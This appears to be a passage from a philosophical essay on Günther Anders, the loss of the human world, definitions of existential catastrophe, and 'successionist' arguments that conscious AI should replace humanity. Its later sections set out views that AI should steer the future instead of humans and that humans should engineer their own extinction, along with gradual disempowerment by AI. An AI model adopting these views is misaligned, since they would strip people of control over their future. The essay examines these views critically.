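Even if shame explains why a perfect successor attracts some people, that does not show they are wrong to be attracted. A woman may believe that her sister plays the piano better than she does because she grew up ashamed of her own playing, but her sister may in fact play better, and one has to listen to both of them to find out.

A debunking argument discredits a belief by explaining where it came from. At most, it shows that holding the belief is poor evidence that it is true. If T. would have felt inferior to the machines whether or not they were superior in any way that matters, his feeling is not evidence that they were. Someone who welcomes a successor only because the idea appeals to him should therefore become less confident when he learns that the appeal comes from shame. But if someone argues that the successors would have much better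 lives, the quality of her argument doesn't depend on how she feels about having been born.

Opponents of replacement care about humanity partly because they belong to it, and they would presumably have cared just as much about any other species they had been born into. If a suspect origin were enough to discredit the wish for a successor, it would also discredit the wish to keep humans.

T.'s feeling also had some basis in fact. The machines were more precise than his hands, as Anders would admit. If T. made a mistake, it was to infer from this that they were better than him in general.

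### A standard that favours machines

A stronger argument builds on that mistake. According to this argument, ashamed people go wrong because they compare humans and machines only in respects where machines do well. Political Theology Network's *technological totalitarianism* describes the shame similarly, as modern humans coming to measure their worth, and even their general moral standards, by the flawless functioning of machines.

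Let *sᵢ* and *hᵢ* be the scores of the successor and of humans in respect *i*, and let *wᵢ* ≥ 0 be the weight that this respect deserves. If overall value is a weighted sum, the successor is better when Σ *wᵢ*(*sᵢ* − *hᵢ*) > 0. Suppose someone mistakenly sets *wᵢ* to zero wherever humans do as well as the successor or better. Every remaining difference then favours the successor, so it wins as long as at least one weight is positive, even if it is worthless in all the respects given zero weight.

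This argument is better than simple debunking because anyone can check for the mistake by asking what the comparison leaves out, without knowing what the other person feels. The instructor counted altitude and reaction time but left out whether anyone enjoys flying. Someone who prefers the automated Earth to ours because nothing there breaks down has left out that nobody there experiences anything.

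The charge is much weaker against someone who prefers the conscious successors. These successors have experiences, flourish and remember us, so a person who favours them may have taken into account nearly everything that the opponent of replacement cares about. The charge also weakens as machines improve. The machines at the 1942 exhibition were good at speed and precision. If machines also became good at conversation, music and friendship, a standard limited to what machines do well would cover most of what people value in one another. Opponents would then have to name something valuable that no artificial successor could have, and fragility is one candidate.

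They would also have to say what the right standard is, which Anders makes difficult. His early philosophy, according to Political Theology Network's *promethean speculations*, treats the human being as unfinished and indeterminate. If nothing settles what a human being should be, it is hard to say that people who remodel themselves to suit their machines have chosen the wrong standard. The reviewer in Public Discourse similarly complains that Anders has no account of human nature by which to judge a technology, and proposes to supply one from Christian metaphysics.

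Anders can answer more modestly that we can see the instructor's standard is wrong for people without having a complete standard of our own, just as we can see that a river is not a badly built canal. He also argues in his introduction that people can change only within limits, and may be unable to do what their products require of them. But this is an argument against forcing humans to adapt, and an artificial successor designed for the machines from the start would have nothing to adapt to. Anders also cannot object to every standard that comes from our products, because he wants our imagination to grow until it can grasp what our weapons do.

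A thought experiment about two possible successors can separate shame from other reasons for wanting one. Both have the same abilities, equally happy lives and the same knowledge of human history, but engineers built one, and the other evolved on a distant planet, where its members are born and grow up much as we do. A person who prefers the built one, and can give no reason except that someone designed it, has the preference that Anders attributed to T. Many defenders of replacement would presumably welcome either. They may still be wrong to think that a successor could make up for the loss of humanity, but they do not prefer made things to born ones, so Anders's diagnosis does not apply to them.

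## Losing the human world while humans survive

People could lose the human world without dying out or wishing for a successor. Anders had two phrases for what can go wrong between people and their world. "Man without world" is the title of *Mensch ohne Welt* (1984), a collection of his writings on art and literature. "A world without us" comes from the epigraph to the second volume of *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1980).

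One essay in the 1984 collection is about Franz Biberkopf, the hero of Alfred Döblin's novel *Berlin Alexanderplatz*, who leaves prison and can't find a place for himself in Berlin, though the city is as busy as ever. Anders also applied the phrase to workers under capitalism, and Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, reads him as saying that it may be true of every human being. Politics could address the workers' condition, but it couldn't change the fact that humans are born without a world that suits them.

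The epigraph rewrites Marx's remark that philosophers have only interpreted the world and that the point is to change it. Anders replies that changing the world is not enough, because we do that anyway, and much of the change happens without our doing anything. He says we must also interpret the change so that we can change it, or the world will go on changing without us and may end as a world without us. An unofficial English version of the volume, made from the Spanish translation, has "That is all we have ever done" for the second sentence. The German is "Das tun wir ohnehin" ("we do that anyway"), which describes a change that goes on whether or not anyone has decided on it.

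Anders's epigraph uses "without us" in two senses. When the world changes without us, people are still in it but have no say in how it changes, as in the case of humans without control. A world without us has no people in it, which would be true of the barren Earth, the automated Earth and the conscious successors. Anders moves from the first sense to the second as if being left out led to our disappearance, but the epigraph doesn't explain how.

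### How technology became the subject of history

In *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*, Anders uses "technocracy" to mean a condition of the whole world, and expressly not rule by engineers. Technology has become the subject of history, he writes, and we are merely "co-historical" with it. The German for "merely" is "nur noch", which implies that we used to be more than that. A peasant whose village lies between two armies is co-historical in roughly this sense, because he lives through the war but other people decide how it goes.

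His explanation begins with machines that make machines. In factories that work this way, most products serve to make further products, and only the last in the chain is something a person uses up, such as a loaf of bread or a hand grenade. People have a place only at the start of the chain, as inventors, and at the end, as users. Even the users work for production, because using things up creates a reason to make more.

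The chain would stop if nobody wanted its products, so industry must also create demand through advertising. In a saying from Anders's invented country of Molussia, honest people would pray for their daily hunger instead of their daily bread. An advertisement once urged Anders to buy a pen guaranteed to write under water, although his old pen worked and he had no plans to write there. Advertising makes people more like the animals he had described in his early work, because it fits human needs to the goods on offer. Grelz lists this creation of needs as the second industrial revolution and the atomic bomb as the third. The unofficial English version confuses the order by calling both the third.

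The next step, according to Anders, is that engineers, companies and governments treat whatever can be made as something they must make and then use. He complains that computers already process far more data than people can use, so their owners have to look for questions to fit the answers. He compares us to a condemned man in the *Thousand and One Nights* who will be spared if he can eat a hundred loaves, except that we have set the loaves in front of ourselves.

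Taken literally, this rule is false. No government has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Anders can say that governments use these weapons only if he counts a threat as a use. He also feared that the rule would soon lead to human cloning, but nobody has confirmed a case, and many countries forbid it. His remarks on the arms race contain a better version, in which one side's new weapon forces the other to improve its own, and the first then has to respond. The "must" here comes from fear of a rival, and a treaty can sometimes remove it.

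Meanwhile, factories need fewer and fewer people. Anders proposes a "workers quotient", the percentage of workers needed to keep a hundred workers in the style of life they are used to, and claims that it is falling towards zero in highly industrialised countries. He cites a 1978 report that the Japanese company Kawasaki was boasting of an unmanned factory. He thinks people without work would lose one of life's great pleasures and come to hate their free time.

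In the last step, separate machines combine. A machine needs power, raw materials, spare parts and customers, and it runs best when these arrive as reliably as if a machine supplied them. Anders infers that machines tend to become parts of larger machines, and that this process leads towards a single apparatus with nothing outside it. Within that apparatus, people would count only as parts, raw material or consumers. He notes that a fault anywhere could then stop everything, so the parts would have to keep some independence.

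These steps don't fully fit together, because industry needs buyers but fewer and fewer workers, and people without wages can't buy much. Anders writes that industry dreams of "paupers endowed with means", but he doesn't explain where the means will come from once the work is gone. In a footnote he imagines production without consumers, with loudspeakers still broadcasting day and night to the streets of a ruined city. This is very close to the automated Earth. Anders finds it ghostly because a broadcast exists only to be consumed as it is transmitted, and nobody is there to consume it.

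### The man at the pinball machine

The volume also contains the essay "The Obsolescence of the Human World" ("Die Antiquiertheit der Menschenwelt"), which Anders wrote in 1961 from a diary he had kept in Tokyo in 1958. Despite its title, most of it is about pachinko, a Japanese form of pinball, and factory work. The title refers to a human world that living people can lose, so the essay supports Bellafiore's reading better than the 1956 passage does, where the human world is the larger whole that outlasts each person.

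One evening at seven Anders saw a man with an artificial leg playing intently at one of the machines, and he saw him there again towards midnight. Anders rejects the obvious explanation, that the man was lonely and the machine took the place of a girlfriend, because it assumes that people still deal mainly with other people. He thinks they now live in a world of things and machines that also contains some people, and that psychologists ought to study how they feel about the machines. He saw rage and a desire for revenge in the player's face, and concluded that the man was taking revenge on this machine for what the machines at work had done to him. The man could not do so at work, because hatred of machines is taboo in both East and West, so much so that, Anders says, an American employer would sooner hire a communist than a machine-breaker.

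Anders infers a lot from a stranger's face. He proposes asking the man but instead infers the answer from his expression, and he never establishes that the man worked in a factory.

In the essay, Anders concedes that factory workers are better paid than ever and that their work is physically lighter, but he thinks they have lost the experience of making something. A potter has the pot in mind while he works and holds it in his hands at the end. Someone who performs one step out of hundreds cannot guide his movements by the finished product, and would hold up the line if he tried. In an automated factory, a worker sits and watches for warning signals, perhaps secretly hoping for a breakdown so that he can do something.

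Workers tended machines to build the plane that bombed Hiroshima, a pilot flew it, and another man operated the mechanism that released the bomb. Each served a machine, and Anders thinks the pilot could truthfully say that he had only taken part. Anders calls this kind of activity "service" and claims that it has replaced both making and acting. That goes too far, because the men who ordered the attack and chose the city did act, in the ordinary sense. But service describes fairly well what most of the people involved were doing, and it suggests how being left out could lead to extinction. If hardly anyone who helps cause a catastrophe sees it as their own act, few people will feel responsible for preventing it.

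If humans have no fixed nature, it is unclear what it would mean to dehumanize them. Zill notices a related puzzle in *Vom Verschwinden des Menschen*. Anders calls his volume a philosophical anthropology, yet declares philosophical anthropology obsolete in one of its essays. In the preface, Anders says that the people of the technological age will remain as they now are, and so have acquired a constancy that humans did not have by nature. This suggests that beings who could always remake their world are dehumanized when they lose that ability, however comfortable they are.

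### "Mere dehumanization"

The two volumes appeared nearly 25 years apart, although Anders had written many of the essays in the second before 1960. In the preface he explains that he put them aside to campaign against nuclear weapons and then against the war in Vietnam. With humanity in danger of real downfall, he felt that worrying about its "mere dehumanization" was "a luxury". He adds that only theorizing about the downfall had no value either. He returned to theory only because he had become too old to campaign.

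Bellafiore names the two ends side by side, as though Anders had given them equal weight. Grelz goes further and writes that Anders was "equally concerned" with physical extinction and with what she calls ontological extinction, the loss of what makes humans human. The preface contradicts this, at least about where he thought his efforts should go. It is less clear whether he also thought extinction the greater loss, because the order in which people deal with dangers depends on how close each one is and how much they can do about it, as well as on how bad it would be.

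There is, however, a simple argument that extinction is worse. The human world cannot outlast the people who live in it, so extinction takes away everything dehumanization takes away, and also kills people or prevents them from being born. Dehumanization could be worse only if a dehumanized life were worse than no life. Anders calls a life without work hellish, but does not say that the unemployed would be better off dead.

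Another common argument is that people who lose their world might one day recover it, while extinction would rule that out. Anders can't easily use this argument, because in the same preface he calls the age of technocracy "definitive and irrevocable". But his epigraph, a few pages earlier, is an appeal to readers to change the course of that age, so he can hardly have meant those words quite literally.

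The preface therefore supports Bellafiore's claim that Anders feared two different ends, but it puts extinction first. The loss of the human world still matters, partly because it could help to bring about extinction. In *We, Sons of Eichmann*, his 1964 open letter to Adolf Eichmann's son, Anders warned that people might be forced into the role of machine parts, raw material or waste. The Political Theology Network's essay on technological totalitarianism concludes that once a system treats people this way, it becomes easier to kill those it has no use for.

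Anders also describes a danger that fits neither of the two ends. He writes in the introduction that nuclear war destroys living beings, whereas genetic engineering could destroy the human species as a species by producing new types of creature. Nobody would have to die, so it resembles gradual change. Even if the new creatures were better than us, such as musical geniuses or mathematicians, he says the "sacrilege against man" would be no smaller than if engineers bred half-apes to tend machines.

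He gives little argument for this, and he can't say that the new creatures would violate human nature, since he denies that there is one. His complaint seems to be that the engineers would be using human beings as raw material. That is an objection to how a successor comes about, so it would not apply to artificial beings built without altering anybody, or to descendants who had changed by their own free choices.

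### Systems that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues (2025) describe something like humans without control in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because people can vote, buy and complain, and because these systems could not function without people. As artificial intelligence takes over more of the work, these systems need people less, and people's votes, purchases and complaints tend to lose influence as a result.

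Companies pay wages because they need labour, and what people buy with them influences what companies produce. If machines do the work, a smaller share of income goes to wages, and most people's purchases have less influence. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so rulers have to offer the population something in return. Governments that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often take less notice of them, and a state that lived off automated industry could be in the same position. Human beings have had to invent and pass on the stories and beliefs that make up culture, which has put some limit on how much the successful ones could harm people. That limit weakens if machines produce and spread much of the culture.

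Each of these changes can speed up the others, for example when companies enriched by automation use their money to influence the government. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose their influence over the systems they depend on, even if no machine seizes power and each does just what its owner asks. They count this loss as an existential catastrophe.

They also explain Anders's "must" better than he does. He often writes as if machines and industry had wishes and dreams. In their account the main cause is competition, because a company or country that keeps people in jobs that machines do better will fall behind one that doesn't. Everyone involved may have sensible reasons for what they do. The two accounts differ most over consumers. In Anders's account, industry looks after people, in a way, because it needs their hunger for its products. If automated companies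 mostly traded with one another, they could do without human consumers, and people might have trouble paying for food and land.

Most people may never have controlled what shaped their lives, but being needed can give people some power even without rights. A medieval serf had no vote and almost no property, yet his lord needed the harvest, and serfs could work slowly, run away or revolt. People in a machine-run world might keep every formal right they now have and still lose the power that comes from being needed.

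Being needed protects people, but it doesn't by itself give them a world. Newborn babies do no useful work, and their families look after them anyway. If machines ran everything and looked after people just as reliably, nobody would go short of anything, and much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues would not happen. Anders's complaint would remain, because people would decide nothing important and make nothing that anyone depended on.

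Even then the human world need not be over. Anders says that reading and playing the piano contain their own purpose, so they are real activities even though they leave no product behind. People without control could still play music together, raise children and quarrel about religion, and so share much of the human world as we have defined it. But Anders did not expect them to spend their time this way. In the essay after the one on pachinko, he remarks that the arcade was packed with players elbow to elbow but almost silent, as in an old film, because each of them was playing alone. If people lived like that all the time, they would have much less of a shared world left, whether or not they were well fed. This could also happen in a society that they governed themselves.

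### Exaggeration and political choice

The obvious complaint is that Anders exaggerates. Morat (2006), in *Die Aktualität der Antiquiertheit*, finds that the first volume of *The Obsolescence of the Human* has become antiquated in many respects and remains tied to the occasion on which it arose. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, notes that Anders used exaggeration deliberately, as a method. This does little harm when he describes a pinball arcade, but more when he makes a claim about who governs. People still have plenty to decide if technology governs a great deal but not completely, and Anders often says "completely". He calls the decline of work unstoppable and says that the merging of machines into one "can no longer fail". He thinks that capitalist and communist countries are becoming alike because technology rules them both.

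Anders responds unconvincingly to two developments that his theory gave little reason to expect. He admits that North Vietnam's victory contradicted his conviction that technocracy had already won, but then argues that the United States was so technically superior that it could be indifferent to its defeat. He had also written in 1958 that broadcasters want programmes to vanish as people consume them. By 1979, viewers had demanded recordings they could keep, and industry was selling them the equipment. Anders reports this fairly but insists that his thesis still stands.

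Anders's defenders deny that he was a determinist. The Political Theology Network's essay points out that he never excuses human beings from responsibility, and reads him as implying that new beginnings are always possible. According to Fuchs, Anders holds that technology and society shape each other, so the machines people have depend partly on the society that built them. Some passages in the second volume support this reading. Anders defends workers who want to take back jobs from machines, for instance by replacing ticket machines with clerks, and says that people who mock them as Luddites are the real reactionaries. He also wonders whether an economy without central planning might leave more "loopholes" for freedom than a planned one. As a man of the left, he finds the idea scandalous, but he thinks it would be cowardly not to ask. If such an economy does leave more loopholes, then people's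 choice of economy affects how much freedom they have.

On the most defensible reading, Anders describes a change that goes ahead unless people decide otherwise. His conduct fits this reading better than it fits his talk of the unstoppable. He says he joined the campaign against the Vietnam war out of duty, although he thought it had only a slight chance of success. If he had believed the outcome was fixed, he would have given it no chance.

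## Which definitions of extinction count replacement as a catastrophe

In 1980 Anders put extinction ahead of dehumanization, but two people who want to prevent extinction may hope for opposite futures. One may want *Homo sapiens* to survive, while the other would be content for humans to disappear as long as intelligent machines succeeded them. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, concludes that the statement "I oppose human extinction" is "meaningless without further details". Part of the trouble is the word "humanity", which writers on extinction use in many ways without any clear agreement, according to the philosophy paper *‘Humanity’*.

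### Definitions that make room for successors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002, defining it as a risk whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The essay *Endgame Philosophy* objects that this definition is far too narrow because it excludes disasters that cause vast suffering but from which humanity could recover. By 2013 Bostrom had revised the definition to a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic ...".

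Bostrom deliberately left humans out of both versions. In a passage reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he sees no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". If people evolved or altered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with today's humans, he thinks that need not be a catastrophe in any sense. His 2002 paper is less consistent. As IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out, it also describes an existential risk as one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled", and replacement would obviously imperil humankind.

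Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He explains that he singles out humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. If we "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he wants "humanity" to include them. To count, a successor must therefore be able to act on moral reasons and must come from us. An intelligent species that happened to evolve after our extinction would not count, because it would not come from us. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future, although his phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" seems to cover it.

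Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds consciousness to the definition. She thinks humans are special among the Earth's species because of their intelligence and their high capacity for well-being. If artificial intelligence replaced us and had both, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, meaning one that gives no extra weight to our own kind. The best definition in terms of extinction alone, she suggests, is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". (She goes on to look for a broader one, because a permanent dictatorship over miserable survivors might be just as bad.)

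An argument by Derek Parfit explains why these philosophers worry so little about whether the human species survives. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit disagrees, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. He thought this should persuade both people who care about happiness and people who care about the arts, the sciences and moral progress. But conscious successors could be happy, write music and do physics. If they took over after the second war, it would still have killed billions of people, but much of what Parfit thought it would destroy could continue without us.

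### Torres's kinds of extinction

Torres devotes a chapter of *Human Extinction* (2023) to what human extinction is, and distinguishes several kinds instead of looking for a single definition. In a Salon article (2023), Torres says there are at least six, four of which matter here.

*Terminal extinction* occurs if our species dies out for ever. *Final extinction* occurs if, in addition, no successors take our place. *Normative extinction* occurs if we have successors but they lack some attribute or capacity that we think essential. *Phyletic extinction*, an idea from biology, occurs when a species evolves into something else. According to *Defining Extinction*, on the website Recently Extinct Species, such a species has living descendants, but none still show the traits by which biologists first described it. Biologists have to draw the line between the old species and the new one somewhat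 arbitrarily.

A single event can be an extinction of more than one kind. Torres's examples of terminal extinction in Salon, the dinosaurs and the dodo, happen to show this, because birds are descended from dinosaurs but the dodo left no descendants.

### The six cases

The table applies these definitions, and the two ends that Bellafiore draws from Anders, to the six test cases. We assume that each case happens long before natural causes would have wiped us out, that nobody has settled on another planet and that no new intelligent species evolves. "Yes" means that the case counts as the kind of catastrophe, extinction or end named in the column heading. "Depends" means that the case leaves open a judgement or fact needed to decide.

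| Case | Bostrom | Ord | Greaves | Terminal | Final | Phyletic | Normative | End of the world as such | End of the human world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barren Earth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Earth without humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Automated Earth | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes | No | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Conscious successors | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Depends | No | Yes |
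| Gradual change | Not in itself | Not in itself | Not in itself | In the end | No | In the end | Depends | No | In the end |
| Humans without control | Depends | Depends | No | No | No | No | No | No | Disputed |

Bellafiore's two ends are close to two of Torres's categories. The end of the world as such differs from final extinction only if humans disappear without successors while plants and animals survive. The end of the human world differs from terminal extinction only in the last row of the table. The distinction drawn from Anders therefore mainly adds to Torres's scheme the possibility that the human world could end while people were still alive.

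The definitions disagree most over the automated Earth. Bostrom's wording leaves it unclear whether unconscious machines are "intelligent life". If "life" requires an organism, they don't qualify, but neither do the conscious successors, whom he surely means to include. If intelligence is enough, the machines qualify, and whether replacement is a catastrophe depends on whether their future is "desirable". Bostrom has warned against a technically advanced society with nobody in it to benefit.

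Under Ord's definition, whether humanity survives replacement by machines without experiences depends on whether such machines can be moral agents. They might weigh arguments about right and wrong and act on the best of them more reliably than most people do. If that is enough to make them moral agents, "humanity" would still exist on a planet where nobody was conscious.

Replacement clearly counts as a catastrophe under Greaves's definition, but she adds in a note that a takeover by unconscious AI need not be one if the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings with good lives. On this view, an automated Earth that lasted for a century and then filled up with happy creatures would be an interruption. We have not specified what the machines in our case do later, and someone who shares her view would want to know that before judging it.

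People can agree on every fact about the conscious successors and still classify the case differently. It is terminal extinction because the humans are gone, but not final extinction because someone follows them. Bostrom and Greaves would not see it as a catastrophe, and neither would Ord, provided the successors respond to moral reasons. Whether it is normative extinction depends on what we think is essential. A person who asks only that successors be conscious and remember us will say no, while a person who thinks a human life has to be mortal may say yes.

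Gradual change is the only case of phyletic extinction, and it is hard to find alarming in itself. If *Homo sapiens* evolved from an earlier human species, that species went extinct in this sense, and few people think of it as a disaster, though as its descendants we are hardly neutral. For Bostrom, Ord and Greaves, whether gradual change was a catastrophe would depend on where it led. If each generation made its children slightly more docile, until nobody could want anything new, the descendants might have lost nearly all of their potential without any generation noticing.

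Humans without control are still alive, so definitions that require extinction don't apply. Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, whether the loss of control is an existential catastrophe depends on how much potential people have lost and whether they could get it back. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord tried to make this easier to judge in 2015 by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Hecker's Cambridge dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018), reports their example of a totalitarian regime that people have a slight hope of escaping. Falling under the regime is one existential catastrophe, and losing that last hope is another. People who handed everything over to machines could suffer the same two losses, perhaps generations apart.

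### Why a definition cannot settle the question

A defender and an opponent of replacement could agree to call the arrival of the conscious successors "terminal extinction" and never to use "extinction" on its own. They would still disagree about whether the event would be terrible.

Torres argues that people who want posthuman successors should count as "pro-extinctionist" if "humanity" means our species, because *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world that posthumans ran. The label is useful when someone calls for preventing human extinction but means something else by that phrase. But it relies on a prediction, since a person could want artificial beings to exist alongside humans. It also doesn't establish that replacement would be bad, because people who do want successors to replace humans can accept the label and ask what is wrong with that kind of extinction.

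Torres also separates *going* extinct from *being* extinct, much as Schell separated the deaths of the living from the loss of future generations. This distinction makes the disagreement between the two sides clearer. Someone who objects only to going extinct has no objection to gradual change. Someone who thinks being extinct is also bad has to say whether it is bad because there are no more humans or because there is no more happiness, art and science. Only the first answer gives a reason to object to every kind of replacement.

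Some of the definitions contain a value judgement, so people with opposite views can both use them. Bostrom's 2013 definition depends on whether future development is "desirable". A defender of replacement will say that the conscious successors have a desirable future because they flourish. An opponent who thinks that nothing could make up for the loss of the human world can answer that a future without it is not desirable, and that replacement is therefore an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Bostrom would disagree, but he would have to argue for his view of what is desirable, because the word alone doesn't rule out the opponent's view. Normative extinction also depends on a value judgement. Bellafiore's "perfect but lifeless successor" would be a case of it if life or imperfection is essential, which his critics would dispute.

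According to Torres, many transhumanists and longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the very distant future) think that creating posthumans is integral to fulfilling our potential. If they are right, a free and contented humanity that irrevocably decided never to create successors would permanently and drastically curtail its potential, even if nobody died and the human world continued for as long as nature permitted. Under the clause about potential, this peaceful decision could count as an existential catastrophe while the arrival of the conscious successors does not. A reader who finds this absurd disagrees with these transhumanists and longtermists about what is valuable.

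Even the "yes" in the first two rows is a classification, not a judgment that the outcome would be bad. Greaves points out that philosophers dispute whether an early end to humanity would be enormously bad, or bad at all. Some doubt that people who never come into existence lose anything. Others give so much weight to suffering that they are unsure the future is worth having, and some think other animals would be better off without us. Convergence Analysis likewise accepts that an "existential catastrophe" might in theory turn out not to be bad, for example if beings unrelated to us made good use of our part of the universe.

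### What Hecker thinks the field has missed

In the dissertation, Hecker argues that existential risk researchers want to save humanity but reason in a way that cannot make sense of what humanity is. Hecker starts with their picture of the future, in which an asteroid or a supervolcano will sooner or later kill everyone unless people have the technology to prevent or survive it. They also see technology as the greatest danger for the foreseeable future. Their remedy for both dangers is to manage technology better, so they think humanity must progress or go extinct.

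Natural disasters then start to look like failures of preparation. Hecker quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who observes that people must have frozen to death on top of the means of making a fire, and concludes that a lack of knowledge killed them. If this is true of every disaster, Hecker argues, the future of humanity becomes a technological optimisation problem, which politics and ethics merely help to solve.

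Hecker thinks the field is wrong to treat technology as a neutral tool that people can use well or badly. Heidegger thought modern technology changes how things appear to people, until everything looks like a stock of resources. He feared for humankind and for "humanity" in the sense of what makes us human, but he took almost no interest in whether the species survived. He thought any attempt to master the danger would only extend the technological way of thinking, and he expected nothing from political action.

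Hecker finds a middle position in Arendt and Anders. They agreed with Heidegger that technology is more than a set of tools, but they cared about survival and wanted people to act. In private notes that Hecker translates, Anders complains that in an age of camps and the bomb "the real tasks are to change beings, not being". He meant that Heidegger should have been trying to save actual people. Hecker thinks Arendt and Anders also saw, as existential risk researchers do not, that the gap Anders called Promethean is a political problem that better engineering will not solve.

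The definitions support part of the criticism. Bostrom, Greaves and Ord want to preserve intelligence, sentience and responsiveness to moral reasons, and an artificial being might have all three. Hecker observes that speculation about the limits of AI is, in effect, speculation about whether technology and humanity are interchangeable. Anyone who adopts these definitions has nearly accepted that they are, without an argument for it.

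A defender of the field could reply that nobody needs a theory of humanity to prevent its destruction, just as firefighters don't need a theory of the family to rescue one. This is a good answer when the danger is nuclear war, but a weaker one when the danger is replacement, because people who are told that the successors would be better than humans need to know why saving humans still matters.

The defender could add that survival comes first because people must be alive to work out what makes them human. Hecker makes a similar point against Heidegger. Bostrom's definition can also cover Heidegger's fear that people would survive only as resources, since such a world would hardly be desirable. But researchers would then have to say what makes a human future desirable, and Hecker complains that they seldom discuss such questions.

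The charge that the field treats technology as neutral is only partly fair. Bostrom avoids the phrase "technological progress" because it suggests that things are getting better, and he recommends slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. But he also conjectures that all important basic capabilities will eventually be developed unless scientific and technological development stops altogether. If building artificial successors is one of those capabilities, people could delay it but could not give it up for good while continuing with the rest of science. None of the definitions depends on this conjecture, so a defender of the field can keep them and still think that humanity could decide never to build its successors.

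## The argument that a better successor would be no loss

If artificial beings replaced us and led much better lives than ours, the future might be better without us. This argument is strongest if we assume the successors are conscious, although in practice it may be very hard to tell whether they are.

### From mind children to worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known early form in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to inherit human culture and then outgrow the people who made them. Humans would benefit from the machines' work for a time but eventually, like aged parents, "silently fade away". Moravec thought little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us, perhaps even how individual minds had worked. This would meet Anders's condition that some memory of us remain. Anders had described a similar family in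 1956, in which a lame father fears he is holding back his gifted children. Anders saw the father's worry as a symptom of shame, but Moravec seems content with the father's role.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" in Scientific American in 1994 and answered that they will, but as our children. He expected the change to begin gradually, with people replacing parts of their brains with better devices until little of the original was left. He also thought we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that we should make sure their struggle was not wasted.

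Dan Faggella, who researches the AI market, calls the machine he hopes for a "worthy successor". He means an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. In *Scott Aaronson*, an episode of his interview series, he says such intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He wants them to have consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing and to produce new kinds of experience. He does not welcome every machine that might displace us, and his conversation with the journalist Robert Wright (NonZero Newsletter, 2026) includes a part on kinds of succession to avoid. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts him among the more nuanced advocates because he opposes human torment and destruction, but it still treats the view as a danger, since people who accepted it might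 give machines the power to set humanity's goals.

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Sigal Samuel's article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, May 2026), Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected at the symposium that AI could be "just a tool for us". Faggella told him that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree.

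It is hard to say how many people share the view, partly because those who sound sympathetic often want something else. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts an interview in which the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes, adding that he wants technology to turn people into immortal beings very unlike us. In October 2026, in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres complained that the new label hides people who think like this. They want posthumans to be "extensions of us", and many of them reject the idea of machines replacing us. They hope for something closer to gradual change than to replacement by conscious successors, though *Homo sapiens* could disappear either way.

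### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, an article of 2017, sets out the case for replacement in steps that a critic can check. In outline, they are:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds with whatever morally relevant traits we choose, including consciousness and a capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the faults that make human lives worse, such as ageing and cruelty.
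3. If a modest sacrifice on our part would make the lives of future generations much better, we should make it, even if different beings would then come to exist.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that sustain humans could support better lives if we spent them on artificial creatures.
5. Humanity could die out without great cost to the people now alive.
6. So, once such creatures are possible, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

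Shiller defends the third step, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, by starting with a case of harm. Most people think it would be wrong to go on warming the climate for our own profit. Yet a different climate policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the people who will suffer from the warming would never have existed under that policy. If their lives are worth living, we have not made any of them worse off. Shiller infers that continuing to warm the climate is wrong because we would be choosing a lower level of well-being for the future over a higher one, and that we therefore also have a reason to choose the higher level when we can.

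A critic could reply that we must not make the future worse than it is already on course to be, but don't have to make it better. Shiller answers that when the future depends so heavily on our choices, it may not already be on any course. This is less convincing about replacement than about climate policy, since people having human children looks very much like a course we are already on. Shiller also argues that nearly every large policy does the future some good and some harm, so if only the harm counted, hardly any policy would be permissible.

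Shiller also extends the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, he thinks the same reasoning favours the artificial child, and that it does not matter whether the child is made of silicon.

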